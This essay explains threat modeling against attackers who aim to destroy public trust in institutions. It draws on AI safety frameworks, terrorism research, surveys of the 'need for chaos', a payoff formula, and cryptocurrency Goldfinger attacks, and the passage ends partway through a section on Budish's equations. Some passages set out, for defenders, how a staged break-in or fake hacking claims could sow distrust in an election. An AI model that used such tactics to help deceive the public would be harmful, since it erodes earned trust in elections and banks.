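# Threat modeling for attackers who want to destroy trust in institutions

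## Threat models and the attacker who wants distrust

A threat model is a written account of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and the attackers' goals, capabilities and possible routes. Software engineers, banks, election offices and AI companies all write them. The attacker in these models usually wants money or a particular result, such as a working weapon or a rival's secrets. Research on terrorism, propaganda and the history of finance also describes attackers who want the public to stop trusting an institution. They can achieve this even if they fail at everything a guard would notice.

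### What a threat model contains

Threat modeling comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *threat modeling* describes a form of risk assessment that covers the attack and defense sides of something such as a piece of data, a computer or a whole system. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a chapter from a book on AI security, gives the usual steps. The analyst draws the system's boundaries, lists the assets inside them and traces how data moves between parts. The analyst then lists threats and weaknesses, ranks them by likelihood and severity, and recommends countermeasures. The chapter opens with criminals who set up a fake hotel to get into a mining executive's computer. The hotel probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which made sense because the fraud was worth millions.

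A complete threat model covers six things. The asset is whatever is worth protecting, such as a vote tally or a customer database. The attacker is a person or group, who should be described in enough detail to distinguish them from other attackers. Motive is what the attacker hopes to gain. Means are the attacker's skills, money, tools and time. The route is the series of steps the attacker takes, using those means, to reach the asset. Harm is the damage if the attack succeeds, and it can affect people who never owned the asset.

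Threat models focus far more on attackers' means than on their motives. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies as of April 2026. Nearly all concern skill and resources. One policy describes "a non-subject matter expert"; another, much more exact, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Some policies describe no attacker. Zhang proposes a grid of six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. All six are capacities, by design, so the grid has no row for motive, even though one of the sample profiles is a small gang "motivated by financial gain".

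For weapons this is a reasonable simplification, because once an evaluator assumes that someone wants a weapon that works, only their capacity is in doubt. In other settings motive changes the attack itself. *STIX v2.1* (2021), a standard language from the standards body OASIS that security teams use to exchange information about attackers, has a field for motive with ten possible values. According to the standard, motive shapes how intense and persistent an attack is. For example, a spy who acts from nationalism may work quietly for years, while a vandal who wants notoriety attracts a lot of attention and soon loses interest.

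The term "threat model" has a second meaning in AI safety. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses it for a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Some of these mechanisms, such as an AI system seeking power for itself, involve no human attacker, so defenders who face a human adversary need the older meaning.

### How it feeds tests and safeguards

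In red-teaming, a team plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by solving problems in a virology laboratory. Some of these tests measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the other means available. A safeguard is any measure for preventing or limiting harmful use of a model, such as refusals or account bans.

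*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places threat modeling near the start of this work, among the methods for identifying risks. Developers work out how someone could misuse a model, test whether the model has the capability this requires, and add safeguards if it does. Several companies publish the last step as an "if-then" commitment to tighten their security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon.

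A threat model's assumptions shape the tests built on it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices attempted biosecurity tasks, some with help from several leading AI models and some with only internet search. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. Testing novices and scoring their accuracy is right if the worry is an amateur who wants a working weapon. But someone who wants a city to panic over a weapon that does not exist has much less use for correct answers, so an accuracy score would miss most of the help a model gave them.

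Red teams have the same limits. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that the team's composition and instructions affect what it finds. For example, a team told to steal a database may not look for ways an attacker could damage trust in the institution.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which defines threat modeling as working out how people could use advanced AI "to produce specific – and in this instance catastrophic – outcomes". This definition suits biological weapons well, but it barely covers an attacker who doesn't care which outcome occurs as long as people lose faith in someone, unless the developer counts that loss of faith as an outcome.

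### Three attackers

A profit-seeking attacker wants money, or something to sell or use. An outcome-seeking attacker needs a specific result, such as a working weapon or a particular candidate's defeat. A distrust-seeking attacker wants an institution to lose credibility, and succeeds if it does, whether or not any other part of the attack works.

An attacker who seeks distrust can be as rational and goal-directed as one who seeks a direct outcome, although people sometimes reserve the term "goal-directed" for the latter. The distrust-seeking attacker's goal is to change what an audience believes, and breaking a lock or stealing a file matters only as a means to that end. An attack can therefore serve this goal even when it visibly fails. A bomb that police defuse outside a ministry still shows that somebody got it there. Exposure would end a spy's work, but it may produce the headline that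 this attacker wanted. The attacker may not even need to keep what they steal. The hackers who robbed the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex in 2025 put the money where nobody, including themselves, could reach it.

Sometimes no attack takes place, only a false claim of one. FBI and CISA's *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Sow Distrust* (2024), a public notice from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and the federal cybersecurity agency, describes people who claimed that hackers had broken into voter registration databases and offered voter lists as proof. Such lists prove very little, because anyone can buy or otherwise lawfully obtain most US voter information. The agencies had no information suggesting that a cyberattack had changed registrations, altered ballots or disrupted the count. FBI and CISA's *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended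 to Cast Doubt* (2020) had given much the same warning.

The two notices are good evidence that the tactic recurs, but weaker evidence about motive, which both titles describe only as "likely". The 2020 notice also names cyber criminals alongside foreign actors, so some of the people involved may have wanted money too. The agencies don't provide any measurement of whether public trust fell.

Established frameworks already describe parts of this attacker. NIST's *risk assessment* entry lists image and reputation among the things at risk. OASIS has a type called the "sensationalist", who exposes sensitive information to embarrass an organization and damage its brand. But the sensationalist mainly wants notoriety, whereas a distrust-seeking attacker may prefer to stay anonymous. Ordinary security planning also tends to treat reputational damage as a consequence of some other harm, as when a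 bank loses its data and then loses customers. For the distrust-seeking attacker, the bank's credibility is the target, and compromising its data is one of several ways to damage it.

The labels describe goals, and one group can have more than one. A government that wants a candidate to lose may settle for the candidate winning an election whose result half the country refuses to accept. An attacker who seeks distrust can also fail. If nobody notices the attack, or if people hear of it and go on relying on the institution as before, the attacker has run risks for nothing. A threat model that treats every possible event as a win for this attacker doesn't help a defender.

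### Trust, competence and trustworthiness

Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution's word or performance without checking it themselves. For example, a voter who accepts the announced result without asking to see the ballots trusts the election office. Confidence in competence is the narrower belief that the office can count correctly. A voter can have one without the other, for instance by believing the staff can count correctly but suspecting them of cheating. An attack that makes an office look clumsy does different damage from one that makes it look corrupt, and would require a different response.

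Trustworthiness is whether an institution deserves to be relied on. Determining this takes audits, recounts and inspections rather than opinion polls. An office can pass every one of these checks in a year when its poll numbers collapse.

A fall in trust does harm mainly because checking an institution's claims takes resources most people don't have. Voters can't recount a national election themselves, and if they stop relying on an honest count, the losing side has less reason to accept defeat. Depositors who lose trust in a sound bank can make it fail by all withdrawing their money at once, and residents who disbelieve a true flood warning stay in their houses. Bales suggests that disinformation could reduce trust in democratic processes, and that AI-generated disinformation could lead people to distrust reliable information, but also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had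 little effect on election outcomes so far. That is somewhat reassuring about attackers who want to change outcomes, but less so about those who want to create distrust, since a campaign can damage belief in a result without changing it.

Losing trust in an institution can be the correct response to bad performance. If an election office lost a box of ballots last year and hid the loss, citizens have good reason to insist on checking its work now, and their suspicion protects them. A threat model that counts every drop in trust as damage will classify auditors, reporters and whistleblowers as attackers. The OASIS vocabulary comes close to doing this, because its "activist" type includes supporters of a cause who try to damage an organization's image, with no exception for those whose accusations are accurate.

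The asset worth defending is the trust that an institution has earned. The harm to look for is a gap between how much people rely on the institution and how much they should. When an attacker publicizes a real fault, the resulting loss of trust is at least partly deserved, and the main remedy is to fix the fault. If the institution wins back public confidence without fixing it, the gap widens.

### A break-in at a vote-counting office

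Suppose someone breaks into a county office where staff count votes. The office keeps paper ballots under seal and can recount them. The three attackers would plan this burglary differently.

| | Profit-seeking | Outcome-seeking | Distrust-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Laptops, payroll records, anything the office would pay to recover | The ballots or the tally in one close race | Whatever will look worst in a photograph, such as the door or the seals |
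| Timing | A quiet week, or just before a deadline if the plan is extortion | After people have voted and before the result is final | When the most people are watching and the office knows the least |
| Secrecy | Hides the theft, or reveals it only to the victim | Hides the act permanently | May hide the culprit, but wants the public to learn of the act |
| Stopping point | When further takings no longer justify the risk | When the change is large enough to swing the race | When the audience stops paying attention |

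A thief would probably not bother to steal the voter list, since most of it is for sale. An attacker who wants to change the outcome has the hardest job of the three. Discovery leads to a recount of the paper ballots, which undoes the tampering, and each ballot altered beyond the number needed adds risk without changing the result.

An attacker who wants distrust does not need to touch a ballot. If the attacker forces a door on election night, the election office cannot honestly say whether anyone tampered with the ballots until its staff have checked every seal, and the attacker can spend those hours suggesting that someone did. When the office reports that all the ballots are in place, the attacker can call the report a cover-up. It would be even easier to skip the burglary and post a picture of some other broken door beside a purchased voter list, which is close to what the FBI and CISA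 described.

The next morning, the office finds nothing missing and no ballot changed. Its defenses have fully succeeded against a thief or someone trying to fix the race. To judge whether they succeeded against an attacker who wants distrust, the office also needs to know how many voters heard about the break-in, what they now believe about the count, and whether they are right. A recount might reassure them or keep the rumor alive for another week. Better locks make a real break-in harder for all three attackers, but they do nothing about a break-in that somebody made up.

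A break-in looks the same whoever did it, so a defender first identifies the attacker from other evidence. The defender then writes down the attacker's payoff, as a formula where that helps, because the payoff determines which routes are worth the attacker's effort. Once the routes are mapped, a red team can run exercises along them to find the steps that an AI model might make easier, and evaluators test models on those steps. The check on safeguards comes last because it requires knowing which attacker each safeguard has to stop, and at which step.

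## Deciding who the attacker is

A broken door at a counting office could be the work of a foreign government, a revolutionary cell, a teenager trying to impress an online group, or an employee with a grudge. The defender usually has to guess which before the police catch anyone. A useful guess covers what the attacker wants, what resources they have, whose reaction they care about, whether they want credit, and what would make them stop.

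### Six candidates

States and revolutionary groups are the most familiar candidates. A government that wants to weaken a rival can pay staff for years to run influence operations on the rival's public, as Russia has done. A revolutionary group wants to overthrow a government or break away from it, and is usually much weaker than its opponent. Kydd and Walter argue in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that such groups use violence to change beliefs. An attack shows an audience how much harm the group can do and how committed it is, which an announcement alone cannot do. The group therefore has a reason to claim its attacks, whereas a government would usually rather deny its own.

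Accelerationists want to hasten the collapse of society, often to build something else in its place. Several of those in recent US cases were white supremacists. Their networks can be small enough for a few arrests to matter a great deal. Zoschak and Keneally (2026), in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, say that arrests of key leaders largely destroyed violent neo-Nazi accelerationist networks such as Terrorgram.

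In 2025 the FBI began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremist" (NVE). Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* gives the bureau's definition: people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Many accelerationists would also fit this definition. *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE*, from PERIL, a research lab that keeps a database of such crimes, reports that some analysts deny the category exists, while others would include almost anyone who wants to cause widespread harm. The EU police agency Europol acknowledged in 2026 that the EU has no agreed definition.

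Many of these people have an unusually small audience. Zoschak and Keneally found that many of the 2025 suspects with ties to 764, an online network that draws in children and pushes them toward self-harm, used violence to impress its members or to join them. Police arrested a 12-year-old in Wisconsin over a series of fires that he believed would get him into one of its subgroups. Someone like this may not care what the public thinks of the police or the fire department.

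People who want disorder for its own sake may never join a movement or commit a crime, and may only spread rumors from a phone. An aggrieved insider has legitimate access, which outsiders lack. Zoschak and Keneally classed seven incidents as grievance-based, meaning the perpetrators wanted revenge on particular people or groups rather than social or political change. Those incidents were violent attacks or plots, so they are only a rough guide to an employee who sabotages a system or leaks doctored files, but the employee's target is probably just as narrow.

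The entries below are assumptions to start from, and a defender should replace them as evidence comes in.

| Candidate | Aim | Resources | Audience | Credit or anonymity | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A weaker rival | Paid staff, contractors, years of time | The rival's public | Anonymity, to avoid retaliation | Penalties that outweigh the gains, or better relations |
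| Revolutionary group | A new government, or its own territory | Members, weapons, some local support | The government, and the people the group hopes to lead | Credit, because it needs to look strong | A settlement, defeat, or the loss of its supporters |
| Accelerationist | Collapse of the present order | A few people and an online network | Sympathizers who might copy the attack | Credit for the cause | Arrest; no concession would help |
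| Nihilistic violent extremist | Destruction, and often standing among peers | Often one young person acting alone | An online group | Credit inside the group | Losing the group, or finding a better one |
| Individual who wants disorder | Upheaval, sometimes in the hope of higher status | A phone and spare time | Followers and strangers online | Varies | Boredom, or recognition elsewhere |
| Aggrieved insider | Revenge on an employer or colleague | Access and inside knowledge | The employer, sometimes the public | Anonymity, at least while still employed | A settled grievance, or loss of access |

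### Does anyone want distrust for its own sake?

Nobody in the table has distrust as an aim. A skeptic could conclude that almost nobody seeks it for its own sake, and that a threat model should focus on what these people do want.

Kydd and Walter's research supports the skeptic. They coded the ultimate goals of the 42 groups on the US State Department's October 2005 list of foreign terrorist organizations. Some groups had several goals: 31 wanted regime change, 19 wanted territory, four wanted a change of policy and one wanted to preserve the status quo. The closest to an exception is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Kydd and Walter list its goals as seizing power in Japan and hastening the apocalypse, and code it under regime change.

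This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kydd and Walter define terrorism as violence in pursuit of political goals, which excludes any group that only wants destruction. They also say that the State Department's list is not representative of terrorist groups. The list leaves out individuals, whose motives may be quite different from those of the organizations they fight for. In the 2025 US cases, Zoschak and Keneally could tie only 12 of 92 suspects to a specific group.

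Surveys of ordinary citizens seem to support the opposite conclusion. For *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux ran eight surveys in the US between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 respondents. They measured a "need for chaos", which they define as a desire to start afresh by destroying the established order, by asking respondents how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Most people disagreed. In the first survey, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

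In five of the surveys, Petersen and colleagues showed people real rumors that were damaging to either Democrats or Republicans, and asked whether they believed each rumor and might share it. When a person's need for chaos was one standard deviation higher, their intention to share was about 10 percentage points higher on average (4 to 19 points, depending on the survey), and their belief was about seven points higher. High scorers were more willing to share rumors about both parties, including their own, as one would expect from people whose target is the whole political system. They were also slightly less likely to say they chose a rumor because it was close to the truth, and slightly more likely to say it would mobilize people against groups they disliked.

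Petersen and colleagues think that people seek chaos because they crave status, feel that they are losing it, and hope to do better after an upheaval. The link between craving status and wanting chaos was strongest among people who felt lonely or near the bottom of society. If their explanation is right, even most chaos-seekers want chaos as a means to gain status.

In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues tried to separate people who want destruction as a means to an end from people who enjoy it. They asked 12,250 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia how much they agreed with seven statements, then grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers. Between 8% and 13% in each country were "Rebuilders", who wanted to tear down institutions but mostly didn't enjoy disasters or destruction. A "High Chaos" group agreed strongly with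 all seven statements. It made up 3% of the sample in the UK, 5% in the US, 8% in Australia and 10% in Canada.

The estimate that one American in twenty wants to see society destroyed is doubtful for several reasons. It depends heavily on where researchers draw the line. *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, an early paper on the scale, reported that up to 40% of Americans had chaotic motives to some degree. Some people also don't take surveys seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues found a middle group, 15% to 21% of each sample, that tended to choose the midpoint of other scales as well. In the US and UK, members of this group often admitted to giving insincere answers.

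The High Chaos group may have a similar problem. All seven statements point in the same direction, so anyone who agrees with every statement ends up in the group. In both the US and the UK, this group agreed more than the Low Chaos group with all six policy statements tested, including a halt to immigration and the view that the death penalty is never justified. Several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a habit of agreeing would produce this pattern. Petersen and colleagues checked for this habit in some of their own surveys by adding two statements with the opposite meaning. The spread of scores hardly changed, so the habit probably doesn't explain most of the results.

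Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) raise a different criticism in *Mindset to gain?*, that many scores above zero may reflect general dissatisfaction. In their two samples, of 2,704 and 3,002 US adults, respondents agreed most with the statements about failing institutions and least with the one about destroying beautiful things. Respondents also chose between a deal that would certainly save two million of six million jobs and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving them all. Half saw the same options described as job losses. Most people gambled when the options were described as losses and played safe when they were described as gains. The very highest scorers did the reverse, which suggests that they were weighing what they might win or lose rather than choosing risk every time. This is only weak evidence against a taste for destruction, because both options saved the same number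 of jobs on average and very few respondents scored that high.

It is also unclear how well any of these answers predict behavior. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports. They cite earlier research in which stated willingness to share news matched actual sharing, and they found that high scorers played more aggressively in a game with real money at stake. Neither result shows that someone would attack an institution.

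The skeptic is probably right about most attackers' final aims, but an attacker can also seek distrust as a means to something else. A rebel who gains whenever people lose faith in the police is a distrust-seeking attacker, even if the rebel's final aim is revolution. In the short run, the distinction makes little difference to the defender. On election night, the election office has to check the same seals and answer the same rumor in either case.

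The final aim matters more over months or years, because it affects when the attacker will stop, switch methods or hold back. A group that undermines the police to win a province may stop if it gets the province, but nobody can offer a deal to a group that wants everything to collapse. A state may avoid starting a panic in a rival's banks if it keeps money there. Rebels who hope to govern may leave some institutions alone, because they will eventually need people to trust courts and a currency.

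### How common each motive is

Data on attackers' motives are incomplete. Zoschak and Keneally identified 74 violent attacks and disrupted plots in the US in 2025. They attributed 16 to subcultures of nihilistic violence and six to supporters of Islamic State. Anti-government beliefs, white supremacy and the Israel-Hamas conflict accounted for three each. In 32 cases the motive was unknown or unclear. Nihilism was the most common known motive, but its true share could range from about a fifth to almost two thirds. Nihilistic attackers also aren't necessarily trying to destroy trust in institutions. A teenager might attack a school to win admiration online, for example.

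The FBI's figures are larger and harder to interpret, and they count investigations rather than attacks or convictions. According to PolitiFact, FBI director Kash Patel told senators in September 2025 that "a large chunk" of 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations concerned nihilistic violent extremism. IANS's *FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,474 such cases pending in November 2026, after a rise of about 85% during the year, which would imply roughly 800 at the start of 2026. But *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the US counterterrorism research center NCITE, gives the FBI's count in December 2025 as more than 350 investigations connected to 764 and other nihilistic groups. The two figures may cover different sets of cases. Some of the growth may also come from agents applying a new label to familiar crimes.

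The evidence about networks of fake accounts is better. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), Appel, Kim and colleagues studied 49 networks that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram. Meta classified 36 of them, or 73%, as financially motivated. These networks posted about US politics to attract clicks, and many operated from the Balkans or South Asia. The other 13 were trying to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Five of those came from Russia, two from Iran and two from the US.

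There were more commercial networks than strategic ones, but each type had about half of the total views across Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the commercial networks had about 119 million views and the strategic networks had 56 million. On Instagram, the strategic networks had almost all of the roughly 70 million views.

Some networks have two motives. Rally Forge, a US marketing firm, ran fake profiles for the nonprofit Turning Point USA and paid workers to post opinions under invented identities. The workers wanted money, while the client had a political motive. In this case the defender mainly needs to understand the client, since the firm will probably stop when the client stops paying.

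The 73% figure covers only networks that Meta caught, and Meta included commercial networks only if they had posted some political content, so it is not a base rate for all fake accounts. The data also predate the wide use of generative AI, so they can't show how many people who misuse AI models today want money. Still, a defender who finds a network of fake accounts spreading election rumors should check early whether anyone is earning money from the clicks.

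### Telling critics from attackers

An institution that mistakes journalists and whistleblowers for attackers loses their help in finding its faults. If people learn of the mistake, they will have good reason to trust the institution less.

Labels that describe an attitude make this mistake easier. Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, argues that the FBI's new term could apply to anyone from sexual predators to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing a health insurance executive. Just Security's article calls some of this criticism overstated, but agrees that officials could abuse such a broad term, especially to draw attention away from white supremacist violence. The FBI's definition does require criminal conduct, and a report by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (FBI and DHS 2022) says that activism and strong rhetoric alone are not violent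 extremism. A bank that adopted the idea of an attacker who hates institutions might leave out these limits.

Appel and colleagues use a definition that gives defenders a better starting point. In a deceptive network, people coordinate with each other and mislead their audience about who they are. Their posts don't have to be false. A defender can turn this into two questions:

1. Is someone deceiving the audience about who is speaking, or about the evidence? Fake profiles, forged documents and staged break-ins all count.
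2. Are several people or accounts working together while pretending to be independent?

If the answer to both is yes, the defender should treat the activity as an attack, whatever opinion it expresses. If the answer to both is no, the speaker is a critic, even if the criticism is harsh or mistaken, and the institution should respond to what they said. A single yes is a reason to look for more evidence. Damage to the institution's reputation is not part of the test, because accurate criticism can do more damage than a lie.

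Withholding a name, as a whistleblower might, is not deception in this sense, but one person posing as forty employees is. Open coordination is not in itself suspicious, since newspapers often investigate together and unions run campaigns.

The test will miss some attackers. A public figure who falsely claims election fraud under their own name may do more damage than any fake account. Unless the defender can show that this person faked the evidence or knew it was false, the test treats them as a critic. Missing such attackers is probably safer than letting institutions judge the sincerity of their opponents.

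False names and secret coordination don't always indicate an attacker, since dissidents under a repressive government may need both to stay out of prison. A foreign intelligence service may invent a persona to leak genuine documents. The persona is part of an attack, but the documents may reveal real wrongdoing, and a reporter who checks and publishes them is doing their job. Ordinary users who pass on a network's posts aren't attackers either. In the 2020 data, three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, largely because users with no connection to them reshared their posts.

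The test identifies deception rather than motive, so it would have flagged the commercial networks along with the political ones. It also requires information that outsiders rarely have. Even Appel and colleagues relied on Meta to say which accounts belonged to which network. Someone outside the department under criticism should apply the test, because an institution has an interest in discrediting its critics.

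### A one-page attacker profile

A profile is a one-page summary of the defender's best guess about the attacker and the evidence for it. The two cases below show how much the entries in the same fields can differ.

In February 2025 Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old in Wisconsin, murdered his parents. According to federal authorities, he wanted the money and freedom to start a revolution and assassinate President Trump. The other case is a group in Kosovo, one of the commercial networks that Appel and colleagues studied. From June to October 2020, it used a compromised comedy page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to websites that copied content from Fox News. Other users reshared the posts hundreds of thousands of times.

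| | Casap | The Kosovo network |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Collapse of the existing order and a white supremacist revolution | Money, probably from visits to the linked websites |
| Role of distrust | Probably a means, since people who have given up on the government may accept a revolution | A by-product |
| Target | The president | Facebook users interested in US politics |
| Resources | His parents' money; encouragement from contacts abroad | One compromised page, six fake accounts, copied articles |
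| Audience | Probably sympathizers who might join or imitate him | Anyone likely to click or share |
| Credit or anonymity | Unclear for himself, but the public would need to know the cause | Anonymity, because exposure ends the income |
| What would make them stop | Arrest | Removal of the accounts, or loss of the income |
| Evidence of motive | His stated wish to "save the white race", as federal authorities report it | Meta's classification of the network |
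| What would change this assessment | Signs that he mainly wanted his online contacts' approval | A client who paid for particular messages |

Even with this much evidence, experts disagree about Casap. The FBI called him a nihilistic violent extremist, while Zoschak and Keneally list the case under white supremacism. Just Security's article also argues that his stated motive probably belonged in the FBI's category for racially or ethnically motivated extremists. The classification affects which targets a defender protects. Nearly a third of the 2025 incidents had no specific target, and nihilistic actors committed at least 73% of those, whereas a white supremacist is more likely to choose victims who fit the ideology. The profile should include both readings until the evidence favors one.

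## Writing down what the attacker gains and loses

A profile names the attacker's aim, but a defender also needs to know whether a particular defense makes an attack more or less attractive. A simple formula for the attacker's expected payoff helps with this:

*U = sV + qP − c − qF*

Here *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds in the ordinary sense, such as a thief getting away with the money, and *V* is what that success is worth to the attacker. *q* is the chance that defenders detect the attack and the public hears about it, and *P* is what that publicity is worth to the attacker. *c* is the cost of the attack, and *F* is the punishment. If *U* is below zero, an attacker who weighs gains against losses will not attack.

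All the terms need the same unit, which is hard to choose when one of them measures distrust. *P* can be read as the most the attacker would pay to get the same publicity some other way. The dollar figures in the examples below are illustrative and don't come from any real attack.

### A thief and a distrust-seeker

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing $1 million from a bank. The attempt costs $100,000, publicity is worth nothing to the thief, and the punishment is as bad as losing $500,000. If *q* is 0.5, the thief expects $50,000 in loot, $100,000 in costs and $250,000 in punishment, so *U* is −$300,000. If better monitoring raises *q* to 0.9, the expected punishment rises to $450,000 and *U* falls to −$500,000.

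This thief should not attempt the theft in either case, but better monitoring could deter a more skilled one. To break even, a thief needs a 35% chance of success when *q* is 0.5 and a 55% chance when *q* is 0.9.

A distrust-seeker who attacks the same bank has the same costs but doesn't want the money, so *V* is zero. Publicity is worth $200,000 to this attacker, and no court can reach them, so *F* is also zero. If *q* is 0.5, the expected value of the publicity equals the cost, and *U* is $0. If better monitoring raises *q* to 0.9, *U* rises to +$80,000, so the same monitoring that makes theft less attractive makes this attack worthwhile.

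The two terms containing *q* add up to *q*(*P* − *F*). Detection therefore deters attackers who lose more from punishment than they gain from publicity, and encourages those who gain more than they lose. The chance of success makes no difference to the distrust-seeker, because it only multiplies *V*. A stronger vault helps against this attacker only if it makes the attack more expensive or less newsworthy.

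| Attacker | *U* with 50% detection | *U* with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | −$300,000 | −$500,000 |
| Distrust-seeker beyond the reach of punishment | $0 | +$80,000 |
| Distrust-seeker with a one-in-five chance of punishment after detection | −$50,000 | −$10,000 |
| Distrust-seeker who faces certain punishment after detection | −$250,000 | −$370,000 |
| Distrust-seeker beyond the reach of punishment, when detection stays quiet | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

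The third and fourth rows show what happens when the distrust-seeker can face the same $500,000 punishment. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the attack loses money, but better detection reduces the loss. Better detection begins to deter this attacker only when the chance of punishment passes 40%, because the expected punishment then exceeds the $200,000 value of the publicity. A much lower chance, about 18%, is enough to make the attack lose money, even with 90% detection.

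In the last row, the bank notices the intruder and tells only the police and its regulator. The public hears nothing, so the distrust-seeker has spent $100,000 for no return. A thief gains nothing from the bank's silence, because the police can still make an arrest.

Silence is risky, though, because an attacker who wants publicity can announce the attack, and a bank that hid an intrusion has given its customers a real reason to distrust it. Suppose the secret has a 30% chance of leaking, and the cover-up triples the value of the publicity to $600,000. The attacker then expects $180,000 from publicity and comes out $80,000 ahead, the same as with 90% detection and full disclosure.

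Prompt disclosure with good evidence may work better, because it reduces *P*. If the bank can show the same evening that every account is intact, and this halves the value of the story to $100,000, the attacker loses $10,000 even with 90% detection.

The formula simplifies a good deal. It gives *P* the same value whether or not the attack works, although a bank that loses money usually makes a bigger story than one that doesn't. It also leaves out attacks that damage trust without anyone recognizing them as attacks, such as an outage that customers blame on incompetence.

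### Goldfinger attacks

Much of the formal work on attackers who want a system to fail concerns cryptocurrencies, where researchers can estimate the cost of an attack fairly well. Bitcoin relies on people called miners instead of a central bank. Their computers compete to add batches of transactions, called blocks, to a shared record, and the winner of each round receives new coins. Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power can rewrite recent parts of the record and spend the same coins twice.

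In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) argued that a thief who double-spent bitcoins would probably lose money. Once people noticed, they would stop accepting bitcoins, and the stolen coins would lose their value. But that loss wouldn't deter someone who wants the currency to fail. The paper calls an attack with that aim a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more.

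A government might attack a currency to stop illegal trade, a protest movement might attack it because its members object to it, and investors might attack it because they have bet on a fall in its price.

Their model is a game with two players. Auric gains *A* if the currency is destroyed. Bond represents everyone who uses the currency, which is worth *B* to them. Bond first sets the reward for mining, and ordinary miners spend that much on computing. Auric then decides whether to outspend them. If *A* is smaller than *B*, Bond can save the currency by setting the reward equal to *A*. If *A* is larger, saving the currency costs more than it is worth, and Auric destroys it. Kroll and colleagues describe the reward as a tax that users must pay to keep the currency alive, and its size depends on how much an attacker would gain by destroying the currency.

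Bond usually has to guess *A*. Suppose the currency is worth $1 billion and *A* is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 billion. Bond's best choice is to pay $500 million, which saves the currency half the time. If the upper limit on *A* rises to $2 billion, Bond still pays $500 million, and the currency's chance of survival falls to a quarter.

Kroll and colleagues add that Auric might succeed by bluffing. A credible threat could frighten users, which would lower the price, discourage mining and make the currency easier to attack. This seems plausible, but their game doesn't fully establish it. In the example above, Bond keeps paying however large the threat appears, and the currency collapses only if Auric actually attacks. The bluff works if users panic, or if the threat is so uncertain that no payment seems worthwhile.

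A later paper, *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026), adds an explicit term for outside gains to a thief's payoff. If the network reverses the theft, the thief loses the loot but may keep the outside gain, which plays much the same role as *P*. *BDoS* (2019) describes an attack on mining that the attacker has to announce publicly, though without revealing their identity. This attacker chooses a *q* close to 1 and an *F* close to zero.

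Outside gains also weaken the common reassurance that people who own a large share of a currency won't attack it, because they would destroy their own wealth. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) points out that this reasoning fails if they can earn more elsewhere, for example by betting against the currency.

The other reassurance is the threat of retaliation. In *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020) modeled a victim who can respond to double spending with the same kind of attack, and found conditions under which nobody attacks. But they assumed the coins keep their value. According to *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023), if an attack ruins the currency and the attacker gains from that, the attack is profitable even when the victim retaliates. The victim often has no reason to retaliate, since winning would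 only recover coins that are now worth less.

A recent case shows how hard it is to infer from an attacker's losses that it wants to destroy trust. In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network, began a mining campaign against the cryptocurrency Monero and advertised it as a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, estimated that Qubic produced about 23% of blocks on average and never reached 51% over a full day. Qubic earned 4.0% less than it would have earned by mining honestly.

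Qubic lost money on its campaign while boasting about its power, which looks like a Goldfinger attack. Lee and Kim leave that possibility open. But Qubic may also have wanted to advertise its own token, or may just have been clumsy. Several times it mined two blocks that competed with each other, which wasted its own work. If the aim was to destroy confidence in Monero, the campaign probably failed. Between the start of August and mid-October, Monero's price fell 1.0%, while the price of Qubic's token fell 43.2%.

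### Budish's equations and sabotage

How much would a cryptocurrency have to spend to be safe from its attackers? Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, answers with three equations.

The first describes honest mining. Suppose miners run *N* units of computing power, each unit costs *k* for the time it takes to add a block, and each block earns a reward of *p*. If mining were profitable, more people would join until the profit disappeared, so *Nk* = *p*.

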